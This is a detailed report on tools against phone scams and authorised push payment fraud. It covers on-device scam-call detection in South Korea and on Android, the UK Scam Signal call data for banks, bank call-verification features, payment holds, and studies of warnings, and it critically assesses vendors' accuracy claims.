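A fraudster whose number hasn't been flagged still has to persuade the customer to do something, and software can look for signs of that in the conversation. The South Korean operator LG Uplus says its app, ixi-O, does this. According to GSMA's *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), the company obtained data on real scam calls from the police and the National Forensic Service, removed personal details and used the data to train a small language model.

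During a call, the app detects speech and transcribes it. One model then assesses whether the conversation is likely to be a scam, and another checks whether the voice is computer-generated. If either detects a problem, the phone makes a sound and shows a warning. All of this happens on the handset, so the audio never leaves it, but the law on analysing calls still matters.

Google's Scam Detection works similarly. For example, it might warn a customer if a caller asks her to pay for a delivery with gift cards, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The customer has to switch it on, and it never runs on calls with saved contacts. It beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to let the other person know it is active.

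Availability varies a good deal. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* lists 12 countries for Pixel phones, including the UK, while Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* describes the South Korean services:

| Service | Where it works | How the customer gets it | Accuracy the company has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scam Detection | Pixel phones in 12 countries; Samsung Galaxy S26 in the US | Turns it on in settings | None |
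| Samsung, South Korea | Galaxy phones with recent software | On by default | None |
| SK Telecom | Android phones and iPhones | Installs the A.Dot app | None |
| KT | Any Android phone | Installs two apps | 97.2% |
| LG Uplus | Phones with its ixi-O app | Installs the app | 95% |

In the UK, only the Pixel 9 and later models have Google's feature, so most people who receive a scam call will not have it.

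Google has published little evidence on how well Scam Detection works. It cites a survey of people who tested an early version, and *Use Scam Detection*, its help page, says the feature "is not 100% accurate". Google also reports that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but this figure counts everything it blocked or warned about. One anecdote, chosen by Google, is closer to coached payments and shows the feature working as it should. A Pixel owner in California believed a caller who claimed to be from his bank and knew his name and address. When the warning appeared, he hung up and checked his banking app, which showed no fraudulent charge.

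The security firm Leviathan rated Android phones highest for fraud protection in a comparison that Google paid for. The comparison covered free features enabled by default. Scam Detection for calls is off by default, so on that description it shouldn't have counted towards the score. Google's *How Android protects you from scams* (2025) cites two later comparisons that used the same basis. Android Authority tried an early version of Scam Detection, but a journalist's trial cannot establish how often the software makes mistakes. The only recall and precision figures for real calls come from the South Korean operators themselves.

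### What the South Korean figures measure

KT introduced its alerts in January 2025 and soon reported an accuracy of 90.3%. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* explains that the company had examined 1,528 calls that set off an alert. The figure therefore looks more like precision than accuracy. It doesn't measure recall, which would require checking for scams among the calls that set off no alert.

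Even the precision is uncertain, because the published accounts don't explain how KT judged most of the alerts it counted as correct. An accuracy of 90.3% would mean about 1,380 correct alerts. KT confirmed only 392 of the 1,528 calls on the grounds that the number was on a police blacklist or the caller had posed as a prosecutor or police officer, which leaves about a thousand unexplained. A news report quoted in Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* describes the 1,528 calls as "verifiable", so KT may also have left out alerts it could not check. The company acknowledged false alarms on ordinary calls about bills and debts but gave no rate.

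KT also estimated that it had prevented losses of 16 billion won. This is the 392 confirmed calls multiplied by 41 million won, the average loss in a South Korean phone scam. The estimate assumes that all those customers would have paid without the alert and that none paid after it.

The reported accuracy rose to 91.6% for the first half of 2025 (Financial News) and to 97.2% in the last quarter (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*). Over the year, KT analysed more than 46.8 million calls and believes it prevented 3,000 scams. Because scams are so rare, even a tiny error rate can produce many more false alarms than prevented scams. Wrongly flagging one genuine call in a thousand would have produced about 47,000 false alarms, or roughly 16 for every scam KT says it prevented.

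LG Uplus's 95% figure comes with no description of the test. Its estimate of losses prevented is even harder to believe. GSMA's *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection* reports that the company detected more than 5,500 calls with manipulated voices in the first month of its synthetic-voice check, and that the technology prevented an estimated 290 billion won in losses. That is about 53 million won per call, as if nearly every call would have led to a large theft. By comparison, recorded phone-scam losses across South Korea averaged about 107 billion won a month in the first half of 2025.

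National figures are better evidence because they measure crimes and losses instead of alerts. South Korea recorded 12,554 phone scams from October 2025 to July 2026, down 39.9% from the same months a year earlier, and losses fell by 43.2% to 632.4 billion won. Money Today's *Voice phishing incidents decline for 10th consecutive month…Losses down by 43%* (2026) reports that the government partly credits AI and communications technology for the decline.

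The alerts may well have helped, but too much else changed to tell how much. From November 2025, the authorities and phone companies could suspend a scammer's number within 10 minutes, down from two or three days. Banks, phone companies and police also began sharing data on suspected scams. Losses were already falling in October, before the fast suspensions started and before the government rolled out call alerts in December. Losses had also surged the year before, which makes the later drop look larger.

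### Calls and customers that screening misses

These tools give landline users less help, although more of them report suspicious calls. In Ofcom's survey, 39% had received one on their landline in the previous three months, compared with 32% of mobile users on their mobile. A fraudster can also tell a customer not to use her mobile, as Mrs Y's fraudster did. Scam Detection doesn't analyse calls with contacts, so it would miss a romance fraudster whose number the customer had saved.

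Checks on incoming calls don't help when the customer makes the call. Virgin Media O2 has warned that millions of people may have rung fake customer-service numbers while looking for help, as reported in GB News' *Millions tricked into calling fake customer service numbers, Virgin Media O2 reveals*. SK Telecom's app covers some outgoing calls by warning customers who dial a number that it has linked to scams.

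Calling the police may not help if a fraudster has taken control of the victim's phone. In South Korea, some criminals persuade victims to install an app that intercepts their calls and diverts any made to the emergency number 112. The mobile operator LG Uplus looks for customers whose phones have contacted the criminals' servers. In June 2025 it began warning them through the messaging service KakaoTalk, because the malicious app can delete ordinary texts. It sent warnings to about 3,000 people in the first four weeks.

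A customer who sees the warning and still trusts the caller may be the hardest to protect. Mrs C's fraudsters had turned her against her bank's staff, and they could have told her to ignore an alert on her phone. Google's alert has a "Not a scam" button, which a fraudster could tell a customer to press. KT planned to also send its alerts to K-Bank, a South Korean bank, from April 2025 so that the bank could suspend a withdrawal.

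## Telling the bank that the customer is on a suspicious call

Under KT's plan, K-Bank would receive alerts from software that analyses the conversation. British mobile networks send banks a simpler call signal, which shows that a customer is on the phone while she makes a payment but not what either person has said. Some banking apps and handsets can also detect the call and warn the customer directly.

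### One transfer through Scam Signal

Vodafone launched its call signal service, Scam Signal, in April 2024, according to ISPreview's *Vodafone Launch Scam Signal to Tackle UK Impersonation Fraud* (2024). It became an industry service that November. GSMA's *Mobile and Banking Industries Join Forces to Fight Fraud* (2024) names EE, Three and Virgin Media O2 as the other networks taking part, and NatWest as one of the banks. The networks and banks had together studied network data to find call patterns that tend to accompany fraudulent transfers.

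Suppose a fraudster posing as her bank's fraud team rings a customer on her mobile at 10:20. At 11:00, still on the phone, she tries to send £8,000 to an account she has never paid before. A bank that uses Scam Signal would handle the payment roughly like this:

1. The bank's fraud system notices that the payment is large and the payee is new.
2. Before releasing the money, the bank sends a query about her mobile number. The query may go through JT, a Jersey telecoms company that connects banks to the different networks.
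3. Her network replies with data about her call.
4. The bank's system combines the reply with what it knows about the customer and the payment, and recalculates the risk.
5. If the risk is high enough, the bank pauses the payment, shows her a warning or brings in a member of staff.

The Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, which also offers the service, explains in Telefónica's *Overview, use cases and case studies on the Scam Signal API* (2025) that the network supplies neither the content of the call nor details of the other person. Slides from Telefónica list four items in the reply:

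| Item | Reply in this example | Why it might suggest a scam |
|---|---|---|
| Call in progress | True | Fraudsters often stay on the line until the customer has paid |
| Direction | Inbound | The fraudster usually rings the victim |
| Duration | 40 minutes | Scam calls often last more than 25 minutes |
| Start time | 10:20 | The call began well before the payment |

The UK service may use more than this. Telefónica doesn't publish the full set of risk signals, and GSMA keeps the specification in a private repository so that the service stays effective. This is a sensible precaution against fraudsters, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the service works.

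The slides also state, without a source, that victims are on a call in over 70% of APP scams. This is hard to reconcile with UK Finance's figures, in which only 17% of cases start through telecoms. A scam that starts online can move to the phone, but someone paying for a non-existent sofa on an online marketplace usually has no reason to be on a call. The 70% figure may cover only impersonation scams.

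The network's reply would look the same if the customer were paying a builder during a long call from her sister. The bank therefore has to judge the call together with the payment. A long incoming call should add very little to the risk of a regular £60 payment, but much more to the risk of sending £8,000 to a stranger. The suppliers have not published how much weight banks give to the call.

Telefónica suggests that banks query the service when a transfer already looks suspicious. This helps a bank tell real scams from false alarms among the payments it has flagged. To catch scams in payments that look ordinary, the bank would have to query the service about those payments too.

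### What the suppliers report

The earliest published result is a 30% improvement in scam detection during Vodafone's three-month pilot at one unnamed UK bank. This could mean that the bank went from catching 50 scams in every 100 to catching 65, or from 10 to 13, because the announcements don't give the baseline. They also don't give the number of scams in the pilot or explain whether the bank compared similar payments with and without the signal. GSMA's *Vodafone implements scam signal API* (2025) reports that false alarms also fell, but not by how much.

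FICO, an American analytics company, builds Scam Signal into the software banks use to message their customers. It reported that the first bank to pilot this combination reduced the number of people scammed by 41%, losses by 44% and false alarms by 55% (FICO, 2024).

These results are compatible with Vodafone's. If a bank went from catching 58 scams in 100 to catching 75, detection would rise by about 30% and the number of victims would fall from 42 to 25, or by about 40%. No source gives the real numbers or confirms that both pilots took place at the same bank. FICO's software also sends customers tailored messages that change depending on whether they hesitate or try to continue, so some of the improvement may have come from the messages rather than the call data.

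FICO has since described the same three figures in different ways. *New Technology Can Detect & Prevent Scams in Real Time* calls them "initial results from a bank" and puts "up to" before the first two. *Global Telcos Urged to Support New "Scam Signal"* (2025) attributes them to "UK banks". Because the numbers are identical, the plural "banks" is not good evidence that other banks have repeated the result.

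A GSMA case study from December 2025 gives newer figures, with detection improved by "up to 40%" and a false positive rate of 3:1. Both come from a FICO consultant, who said that the improvement depends on how a bank uses the service, and that banks apply it to card payments as well as transfers. So 40% is the best result, and it may be for card payments rather than transfers.

The 3:1 ratio probably means three false alarms for every real scam, which is how fraud teams usually express such ratios. One flagged payment in four would then be a scam, a precision of 25%. By the earlier calculation for £10,000 payments, a bank could stop every flagged payment and still save money if each false alarm cost it less than about £1,650. But the ratio doesn't measure recall, since a bank that flagged only four payments a year, one of them a scam, would have the same ratio.

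FICO's blog gives the closest figure to a recall rate, a "30% detection rate on social engineered losses on cards". This is a different claim from Vodafone's 30% improvement. If FICO's figure means that the system caught 30% of those losses, it missed the other 70%.

Barclays is a named user, but the results FICO reports for it also concern cards. According to FICO (2025), the service identified nine victims on its first day there, and Barclays forecast a 6% reduction in card fraud. One employee wrote that the service had let them talk a customer out of a cryptocurrency scam. These results are encouraging, but a forecast and nine cases can't establish how well the signal works on transfers.

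All these figures come from companies that sell Scam Signal or organisations that helped create it. Telefónica's page for developers offers accuracy metrics only through "expert consultation". As with O2's call labels, a randomised trial would be better evidence, especially if it also counted the scams the bank missed.

GSMA's case study also reports that the service covers 85% of UK mobile users, through EE, Vodafone and Virgin Media O2. A customer on one of these networks benefits only if her bank uses the service, and the case study doesn't give the number of banks that do.

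### Calls that the signal misses

FICO's version covers ordinary mobile calls, including those over Wi-Fi, and by October 2025 FICO said it also used landline data. But WhatsApp calls leave no ordinary phone record. Telefónica's developer page lists messaging apps among the channels its service monitors but doesn't explain how. None of the four items in Telefónica's slides would obviously reveal a WhatsApp call.

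The direction of the call can also mislead, because a customer who rings a fake customer-service number is making an outgoing call, which looks safer than an incoming one. The signal also fails if the customer, like Mrs E, is using somebody else's phone.

A fraudster who knows about the signal could tell the customer to hang up and make the payment ten minutes later. If the network reports calls that have ended, the bank might still identify the earlier call from its start time and duration. Even if it doesn't, hanging up is a risk for the fraudster, because it gives the customer ten minutes to think or speak to somebody else.

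### Android's 30-second pause

Some fraudsters persuade the customer to share her phone's screen so they can watch her log in and guide her through the transfer. In May 2025 Google announced a UK pilot of a warning for this situation, with Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. The warning is on by default for participating banking apps on phones with Android 11 or later (Kleidermacher, 2025, *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025*).

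The warning appears if the customer opens the banking app while she is sharing her screen and on a call with a number that isn't in her contacts. She can end the call and stop sharing with one tap. To carry on, she has to wait 30 seconds, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*. The pause is meant to disrupt the urgency the fraudster has created.

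Few people have an innocent reason to show their banking app to a caller whose number they haven't saved, so this combination should produce fewer false alarms than a phone call alone. But it misses many scams, including those where the fraudster only reads out an account number or calls from a number the customer has saved. The fraudster also stays on the line during the 30-second pause and can explain the warning away. Google describes a message to the customer but no signal to the bank, so the bank may not know that she saw the warning and continued.

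Google said it would assess the pilot before expanding it. By December 2025 it had extended the feature to most major UK banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States. The only result it gave was that "thousands of users" in the UK pilot had hung up on calls that might have led to large losses.

Google doesn't report how many people saw the warning, so we can't tell from that number how persuasive it was. If 5,000 people ended the call, that could be most of the 6,000 who saw the warning or only 1% of 500,000. Google also doesn't report how many of the calls were scams, or how many customers continued and lost money.

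Other protections against screen sharing don't depend on the customer's decision. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, reports that Android blanks out login fields and payment screens during screen sharing, and that in October Google began extending this from apps to the Chrome browser. Blanking the screen stops the fraudster from watching, but he can still give instructions by voice. Santander's app blocks banking actions altogether if it detects remote-access software on the phone, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*.

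### Checking whether the bank is really calling

A bank knows which customers its own staff are talking to, so it can expose an impostor without analysing the call. Barclays introduced a check based on this in 2018, and Monzo followed in 2023, Which?'s *Monzo customers can now check if they're on the phone* reports. Starling, Nationwide and Revolut now have their own versions:

| Bank | What the customer does | What she sees |
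|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Asks the caller to send a notification to her app | The name of the employee |
| Monzo | Finds "call status" in the security settings | Whether Monzo is on the phone to her |
| Starling | Opens the payment screen | Whether Starling is on the phone to her |
| Nationwide | Opens "call checker" from the app's menu | The employee's name, or a message that she is not on a call with Nationwide |
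| Revolut | Opens the app during a call | A banner showing whether the caller is from Revolut |

At Barclays, Monzo and Nationwide, the customer has to know that the check exists and be suspicious enough to use it, which a well-coached customer is unlikely to be. Starling's check is better placed because it is on the payment screen, which the customer has to go through to send the money.

Monzo told Which? that customers had reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds identified through call status since the feature launched. That figure leaves out victims who never checked. It may also include calls that customers would have ended anyway, because anyone who went looking for the check already had some doubts.

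Revolut's banner, launched in January (Revolut, 2026), appears without the customer asking for it. It also detects calls made in other apps, which may make it more useful than network data when a fraudster rings on WhatsApp. The feature is on for everyone with an iPhone, but Android users have to authorise it first, so it protects only those who have already done so. Revolut's announcement gives no results.

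Revolut's banner appears automatically, so customers also see it when they open the app during a call with a friend. The message that they aren't talking to Revolut is true but unneeded on such calls, and people who see it often may stop reading it. A check that customers have to open themselves avoids this problem, but I would expect it to reach far fewer of the people who need it.

Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes another Android feature, "verified financial calls", which Google planned to introduce first with Revolut and the Latin American banks Itaú and Nubank. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If it isn't, the phone hangs up without asking the customer. The customer only needs to have installed the app and signed in.

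Google's descriptions differ on when the phone ends the call. According to the announcement, it does so if the app confirms that the bank is not calling. Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says it does so if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. Under the second rule, a fault in the bank's systems could cut off a real call from its fraud team.

The phone checks only calls that appear to come from the bank, and it does not check what the caller says. A fraudster who calls from an ordinary mobile number and claims to be from the bank would get through, although Revolut's banner could still expose him.

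None of these checks would have exposed the man who rang Mrs C, because he claimed to be a police officer. A message that she was not on a call with her bank would have given her no reason to doubt him.

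## Warnings, questions and payment holds

A bank may suspect a scam because of a call signal or the payment itself. It can then warn the customer and let the payment through, question her, hold the money while staff ring her, or refuse to send it. The stronger responses should stop more scams, but they do more harm when the payment is genuine. A fraudster who is coaching the customer can weaken all of these responses.

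### From a warning to a refusal

Banks differ in the details, but their interventions typically work like this, from mildest to strongest:

| Intervention | Usual trigger | Cost to an honest customer | How coaching weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | A new payee | A few seconds | The fraudster says the message is routine |
| Warning matched to a scam type | The customer's stated reason, or the bank's own data | A few seconds and perhaps some worry | A false reason brings up the wrong warning |
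| Questions about the purpose | A payment that looks risky | A few minutes and some privacy | The fraudster supplies the answers |
| Short pause | A risky payment or situation | Seconds to an hour | The fraudster stays on the line until it ends |
| Hold with a call from staff | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | Up to four business days | The fraudster prepares her for the call |
| Refusal | Strong suspicion that remains after enquiries | She has to pay some other way, or not at all | The fraudster sends her to another bank |
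| Referral to a branch or the police | A concern that staff can't settle by phone, or a crime in progress | A journey, or police questions about her own money | The fraudster says that the staff are suspects, or poses as the police |

Some banks told Frontier Economics that they used to rely on simple thresholds, such as stopping payments above a certain value, but now choose an intervention based on the type of scam, the size of the payment and the customer's risk. National Australia Bank (NAB) checks a payment with its fraud system when the customer first enters a new payee, according to iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments*. The app tells the customer if the payment looks unusual given their history.

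General warnings have two weaknesses. People respond less to warnings they see repeatedly, as *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* explains. The customer may also already believe the fraudster by the time a warning appears. A report for the Payment Systems Regulator, summarised in IMLPO's *Why behavioural science may be the missing piece*, found that people who think they are doing the right thing often discount information that conflicts with that belief.

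Many customers don't read the warnings. In a survey covered by Finextra's *Banks' scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*, only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying. The survey came from an anti-fraud company, which had an interest in showing that existing warnings fail.

A warning matched to the scam is more likely to work, because it can describe what is happening to the customer. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed victims of online fraud and argue that people in different states of mind explain a fraud to themselves differently. A customer who fears arrest probably needs a different warning from one who expects a large profit. But if the bank chooses the warning based on the reason the customer gives for the payment, the fraudster can control which warning she sees by telling her what to say.

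### Questions and purchase checks

Questions work well on a customer like Miss M, whom a fraudster has deceived without coaching, but they did not work on Mrs C, whom fraudsters had turned against her bank's staff.

Some banks, such as Westpac in Australia with SaferPay, ask customers in the app about the payment they are making. Fraudsters can learn these questions from one victim and rehearse the answers with the next. Questions are more useful if the bank can check the answers. If a customer says she is paying a builder she has used for years, the receiving bank could tell her bank that the account is only a week old.

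Other tools examine the seller's material instead of relying on the customer's description. Lloyds' Scam Check looks at screenshots of an intended purchase. Which? reports that Starling has offered a similar check since November 2025. The customer uploads an advert, a picture of the item or her messages with the seller, and the tool might flag a suspiciously low price or a photo that comes from somewhere else. Metro Bank's checker, run by the AI company Ask Silver, also accepts suspicious emails, websites and letters, and is open to people who bank elsewhere.

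Coaching affects these tools less because the evidence comes from the fraudster. They suit purchase scams, the most common type of APP scam. But customers have to be suspicious enough to ask for a check, and they have no advert to upload when a fraudster phones them posing as a police officer.

### Short pauses

A pause gives customers time to reconsider without asking them to explain anything. Android, for example, imposes a 30-second wait during screen sharing. Monzo lets customers cancel a transfer for 10 to 60 seconds after sending it. That is enough time to notice a wrong digit, but a fraudster on the phone can easily keep a customer talking for a minute.

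Revolut has a longer pause, although it is designed for a different crime. Customers can register trusted locations, such as their home, and a transfer above a set limit from anywhere else triggers extra identity checks and a one-hour delay. This should help if a thief takes the phone, but it won't stop a customer who is being coached at home.

Monzo also lets customers require a friend or relative to approve large transfers. This involves somebody the fraudster isn't talking to, which may help more than a delay, but the customer has to set it up in advance. Cecilie Fjellhøy's warning about romance scams applies here too, since a relative who objects may push the victim closer to the scammer.

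### Holding a payment for up to four business days

UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), as amended, have allowed a bank to take longer if it has established "reasonable grounds to suspect" that somebody other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the instruction.

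The bank may use the hold only to contact the customer or another relevant party and decide whether to send the money. The hold can last no longer than this requires, and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the instruction. If a customer orders an £8,000 transfer on a Friday morning, with no bank holidays ahead, the deadlines are:

- **End of Monday:** the bank must have its grounds for suspicion. It must also have told her about the hold, the reasons for it, and anything it needs her to say or do.
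- **End of Thursday:** the bank must have sent the money or refused the payment.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains what counts as reasonable grounds. The bank needs an objective factual basis, which is more than speculation but less than knowing that fraud has occurred. An unusual payment is a reason to look further, but it is not necessarily suspicious, because even people with regular habits sometimes make one.

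The regulator proposed a list of risk factors, but dropped it after many firms objected that fraud changes too quickly and that a list might encourage unnecessary holds. Banks can consider what their detection technology shows. A long phone call alone would probably not justify a hold under this standard, but it might when combined with a large payment to a new account.

A bank holding a suspicious payment must send it once it has established that the payment should go ahead, even if the full four days have not passed. During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns any interest due, but the customer cannot spend it. The Financial Conduct Authority expects that banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, for instance by phone or in a branch.

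The notice to the customer should explain the risks the bank has identified and its grounds for suspicion, even if the bank needs no information from her. Exceptions apply if telling her would be unlawful or if the bank comes to suspect she is part of the fraud. For a coached customer, this explanation could be the most useful part of the hold, because it tells her something the fraudster has not. However, she may read it out to the fraudster and ask him what to say.

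The delay also makes the fraud harder, because the fraudster has to keep the victim convinced for days, during which she may talk to a friend or ring the police. A romance scam victim who has trusted the fraudster for months is less likely to change her mind in that time.

The bank must cover interest and charges that the customer incurs because of the hold, such as a late fee on her credit card, whether or not it eventually sends the payment. It doesn't have to compensate her under this rule for wider losses, such as the profit she would have made on an investment she missed.

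Banks' power to hold payments covers some scams that the reimbursement requirement does not. It applies to sterling payments within the UK, whoever controls the receiving account. A bank could therefore hold a customer's transfer to her own account at a UK crypto exchange, although it would not owe her a refund under the reimbursement requirement. Neither the power nor the requirement covers payments abroad or ordinary card payments.

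A bank that still has doubts when the four days end must either make or refuse the payment, and the hold gives it no new right to refuse. Firms told the regulator that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. The guidance therefore says that the rule on holds does not prevent a bank from trying to dissuade the customer from doing that too. Santander declined one of Miss M's payments without an effective conversation, which delayed the loss by only an hour.

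Even so, stopping a payment is much better than trying to recover the money afterwards. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* found that sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The evaluation doesn't show how much the new power to delay payments has helped, because that law was outside its scope.

The Financial Conduct Authority expects banks to record the reason for each hold, its length, the value of the payment and whether the money was eventually sent. These records would help to measure false alarms, but a payment that the bank released after a phone call was not necessarily genuine, because the customer may have been well coached.

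### Experiments with simulated payments

The most detailed controlled evidence on warnings comes from a study that used a simulated banking app. For *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) recruited 15,888 UK adults, of whom 8,958 finished the study. The body that set standards for open banking in the UK commissioned and funded it.

Each participant faced three payments in random order: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and contained clues to the fraud. The researchers rewarded people for making the genuine payments and avoiding the fraudulent one.

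Participants were randomly given one of eight versions of the app. Some versions added prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. Others showed warnings mainly when the payment looked risky, and others stressed how much money the customer could lose. The main results were:

| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
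| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary warnings, loss messages and exit buttons | 8% | about 37% |
| Risk-based warnings | No significant change | 65% |
| Risk-based warnings and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. Without them, messages about losing money reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by only about a fifth, and the effect faded when the fraud came third instead of first. Risk-based warnings alone didn't significantly reduce fraud, but people completed more of their genuine payments, probably because they saw fewer needless warnings.

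The best version had both features. In the experiment, where a third of the payments were fraudulent, it led customers to abandon relatively few genuine payments for each scam it prevented. Real scams are much rarer. If a bank used this version on payments of which one in 100 was a scam, and it had the same effects, customers would abandon nearly 40 genuine payments for every scam it prevented.

That figure may be too high. The researchers had told participants that some payments might not be legitimate, and even with ordinary warnings, participants did not complete 43% of the genuine ones. Real customers would presumably be less suspicious of their own builder. Many who put off a genuine payment would also make it later.

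A more serious limitation is that nobody was coaching the participants. The researchers chose scams they could recreate online without a phone call. A "cancel" button may help someone with private doubts, but a fraudster on the phone can tell her which button to press.

The fake tax bill comes closest to an impersonation scam. Messages about losing money had no effect on whether people paid it, perhaps because they feared legal trouble more than the loss. The best version of the app still cut the share who paid from 17% to about 3%. So the buttons can work against a demand that appears to come from an authority, at least when the demand is written.

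*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) used a simulated phone scam to compare 30 people who received a single warning with 30 who received none, measuring how suspicious they felt at each stage. The warned group was slightly more suspicious, by about 0.4 points on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

The paper concludes that one warning is not enough to keep people resisting throughout a complex scam. The experiment was too small to establish whether this is true, because reliably detecting an effect of this size would take roughly 250 people in each group. The results are consistent both with the warning having no effect and with it helping a fair amount.

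Another simulated trial, registered as *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App*, involves researchers from the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. It was designed to compare general fraud tips, tips about a specific scam and a visual warning, all shown just before the customer confirms a payment. This would test whether matching the message to the scam is worth the extra effort.

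### Evidence from real payments

Banks' published figures for real payments are much harder to interpret. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* reports that customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in November and December 2024 after seeing an alert.

This shows that customers notice the alerts, but not how much money the alerts saved. Some of the abandoned payments were probably genuine, and some customers may have corrected a mistake or paid another way. To measure the alerts' effect, NAB would need to know how many of the abandoned payments were scams, and how many similar payments customers abandon anyway when they see no alert.

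One UK bank told Frontier Economics that, after it strengthened its controls, its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. It had introduced holds for riskier payments, more warning screens, new machine-learning models and closer monitoring of incoming money. It is unclear how much the holds contributed, and the 50% figure depends on how accurate the forecast was.

A randomised trial on live payments could separate these effects. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered one with a major online payment platform in China. They planned to assign about 150,000 people to five interventions:

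- a general warning
- a warning based on the purpose of the payment and the recipient
- a spoken warning from an AI customer-service agent, for users who accept it
- a cooling-off period of about 15 minutes, which users can skip by passing an identity check and a manual review
- a block that users can lift by confirming and verifying a series of details

The trial was due to run for six days in August 2023. It was meant to record whether each payment went through, whether the user later complained of fraud, and how much money was involved. The registration lists no results.

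Every group was to receive an intervention, so the trial could show whether a pause works better than a warning, but not whether a general warning works better than no intervention. Counting complaints would also miss victims who hadn't yet realised they had been defrauded, which matters most for investment scams.

Even an experiment with 150,000 people may be too small. If one payment in 1,000 were a scam, and everyone made one payment, each group of 30,000 people would include only about 30 scams. Akesson and colleagues estimate that an experiment in a live payment app might need many millions of payments. It would need far fewer if it focused on payments that a bank had already flagged, as Li and Meng planned to do for some of their users.

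### What trained staff can do

Banks still rely on people for the riskiest payments. They told Frontier Economics that specialist teams often have to speak to customers directly to "break the spell", the industry's term for interrupting a scam and helping the customer think again. In the survey reported by Finextra, 73% of UK adults thought that making customers call their bank to answer questions was not an effective way to prevent fraud, and 75% said the same of delaying some payments for up to 72 hours. But these are opinions, mostly from people who weren't being scammed when they answered.

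The cases of Mrs Philipp and Mrs C suggest that asking questions is not enough. To be useful, a call must also give the customer information, including that fraudsters coach people to lie to their bank. Even that may not help a customer who is being threatened, as Mrs E was.

Nationwide's Scam Checker service, launched in 2021, lets customers who are unsure about a payment ring a free number or visit a branch before making it. Trained staff discuss the circumstances and raise any concerns. If they advise a customer to go ahead and the payment turns out to be an APP scam, Nationwide promises to refund the customer, subject to its terms, which gives it a good reason to be careful with its advice.

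According to Which?, Nationwide estimates that the service prevents £300,000 of losses a month. Nationwide presumably assumes that these customers would otherwise have paid, but people who ask for a check already have doubts, and some would have backed out anyway. Coached customers are the least likely to use the service, because the fraudster will have told them not to discuss the payment with anyone.

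Banks can send a customer to a branch when a phone call doesn't settle the matter. In a list of fraud controls on the Financial Conduct Authority's website, from around 2019, NatWest said it might do this but could resolve most concerns by phone. The journey is a burden for somebody who is ill or lives far from a branch, but it may get the customer off the phone with the fraudster and in front of an employee who can see whether they are frightened.

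Branch staff who think a crime is under way can call the police through the Banking Protocol. This can lead to arrests, as it did in the roofing case, as well as stopping a payment. But few scam payments go through a branch, so staff rarely get the chance to do this.

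## AI in the bank's conversation with the customer

A customer whose payment looks suspicious usually has to explain it by phone or in the banking app. Some banks now use AI in these conversations. Westpac and Lloyds use it to advise the employee talking to the customer. Starling's customers can talk to the AI directly, and one payment company in China has an AI that telephones customers about suspicious transfers.

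### Advising the employee during the call

The Australian bank Westpac has built a call assistant for staff that transcribes calls as they happen, alerts the employee to signs of a scam and suggests questions to ask. The bank's specialist scam and fraud team was piloting the software when Westpac announced it in *Using AI to put scammers out of business* on 29 May 2025.

Marina Karpathios, who leads Westpac's news site, wrote that the assistant can also detect a scammer in the background telling the customer what to say. According to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Scaling Real-Time Scam Prevention*, the software does this by analysing background sound, and it also looks for patterns in the conversation that suggest coercion.

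Background sound helps only if the fraudster is audible. If the customer has him on speakerphone, the software might detect a second voice, although that voice could also be her husband's. If he rehearsed the answers with her an hour earlier, or is texting them to her, there is no second voice to detect. Westpac hasn't published how accurately the assistant detects coaching.

The bank's chief executive, Anthony Miller, said that employees using the assistant were stopping more scams, and faster, than colleagues without it. He gave no numbers and didn't explain how the bank chose who would use it. If the keenest or most experienced staff went first, they might have done better even without it.

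The assistant was still being piloted in July 2025. iTnews' *Westpac is embedding AI across its core "flows"* covers plans that Westpac's executives presented in June 2026 to build AI into the bank's fraud and contact-centre work, but it doesn't mention the assistant. Web searches in early December 2026 found no reports of a wider rollout or measured results.

Lloyds Banking Group announced a similar tool in June 2026. During a call, several AI agents (programs that can carry out multi-step tasks) simultaneously check the customer's identity, analyse transactions and assess the risk of a scam. FF News' *Lloyds Banking Group Deploys Agentic AI to Strengthen Real-Time Fraud Protection* (2026) reports that the employee conducts the conversation, can override the AI and remains accountable for the outcome. The agents run on Envoy, an internal platform that Lloyds launched in May using Google's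 cloud service, according to Scottish Financial News' *Bank of Scotland deploys agentic AI to shield customers from fraud*.

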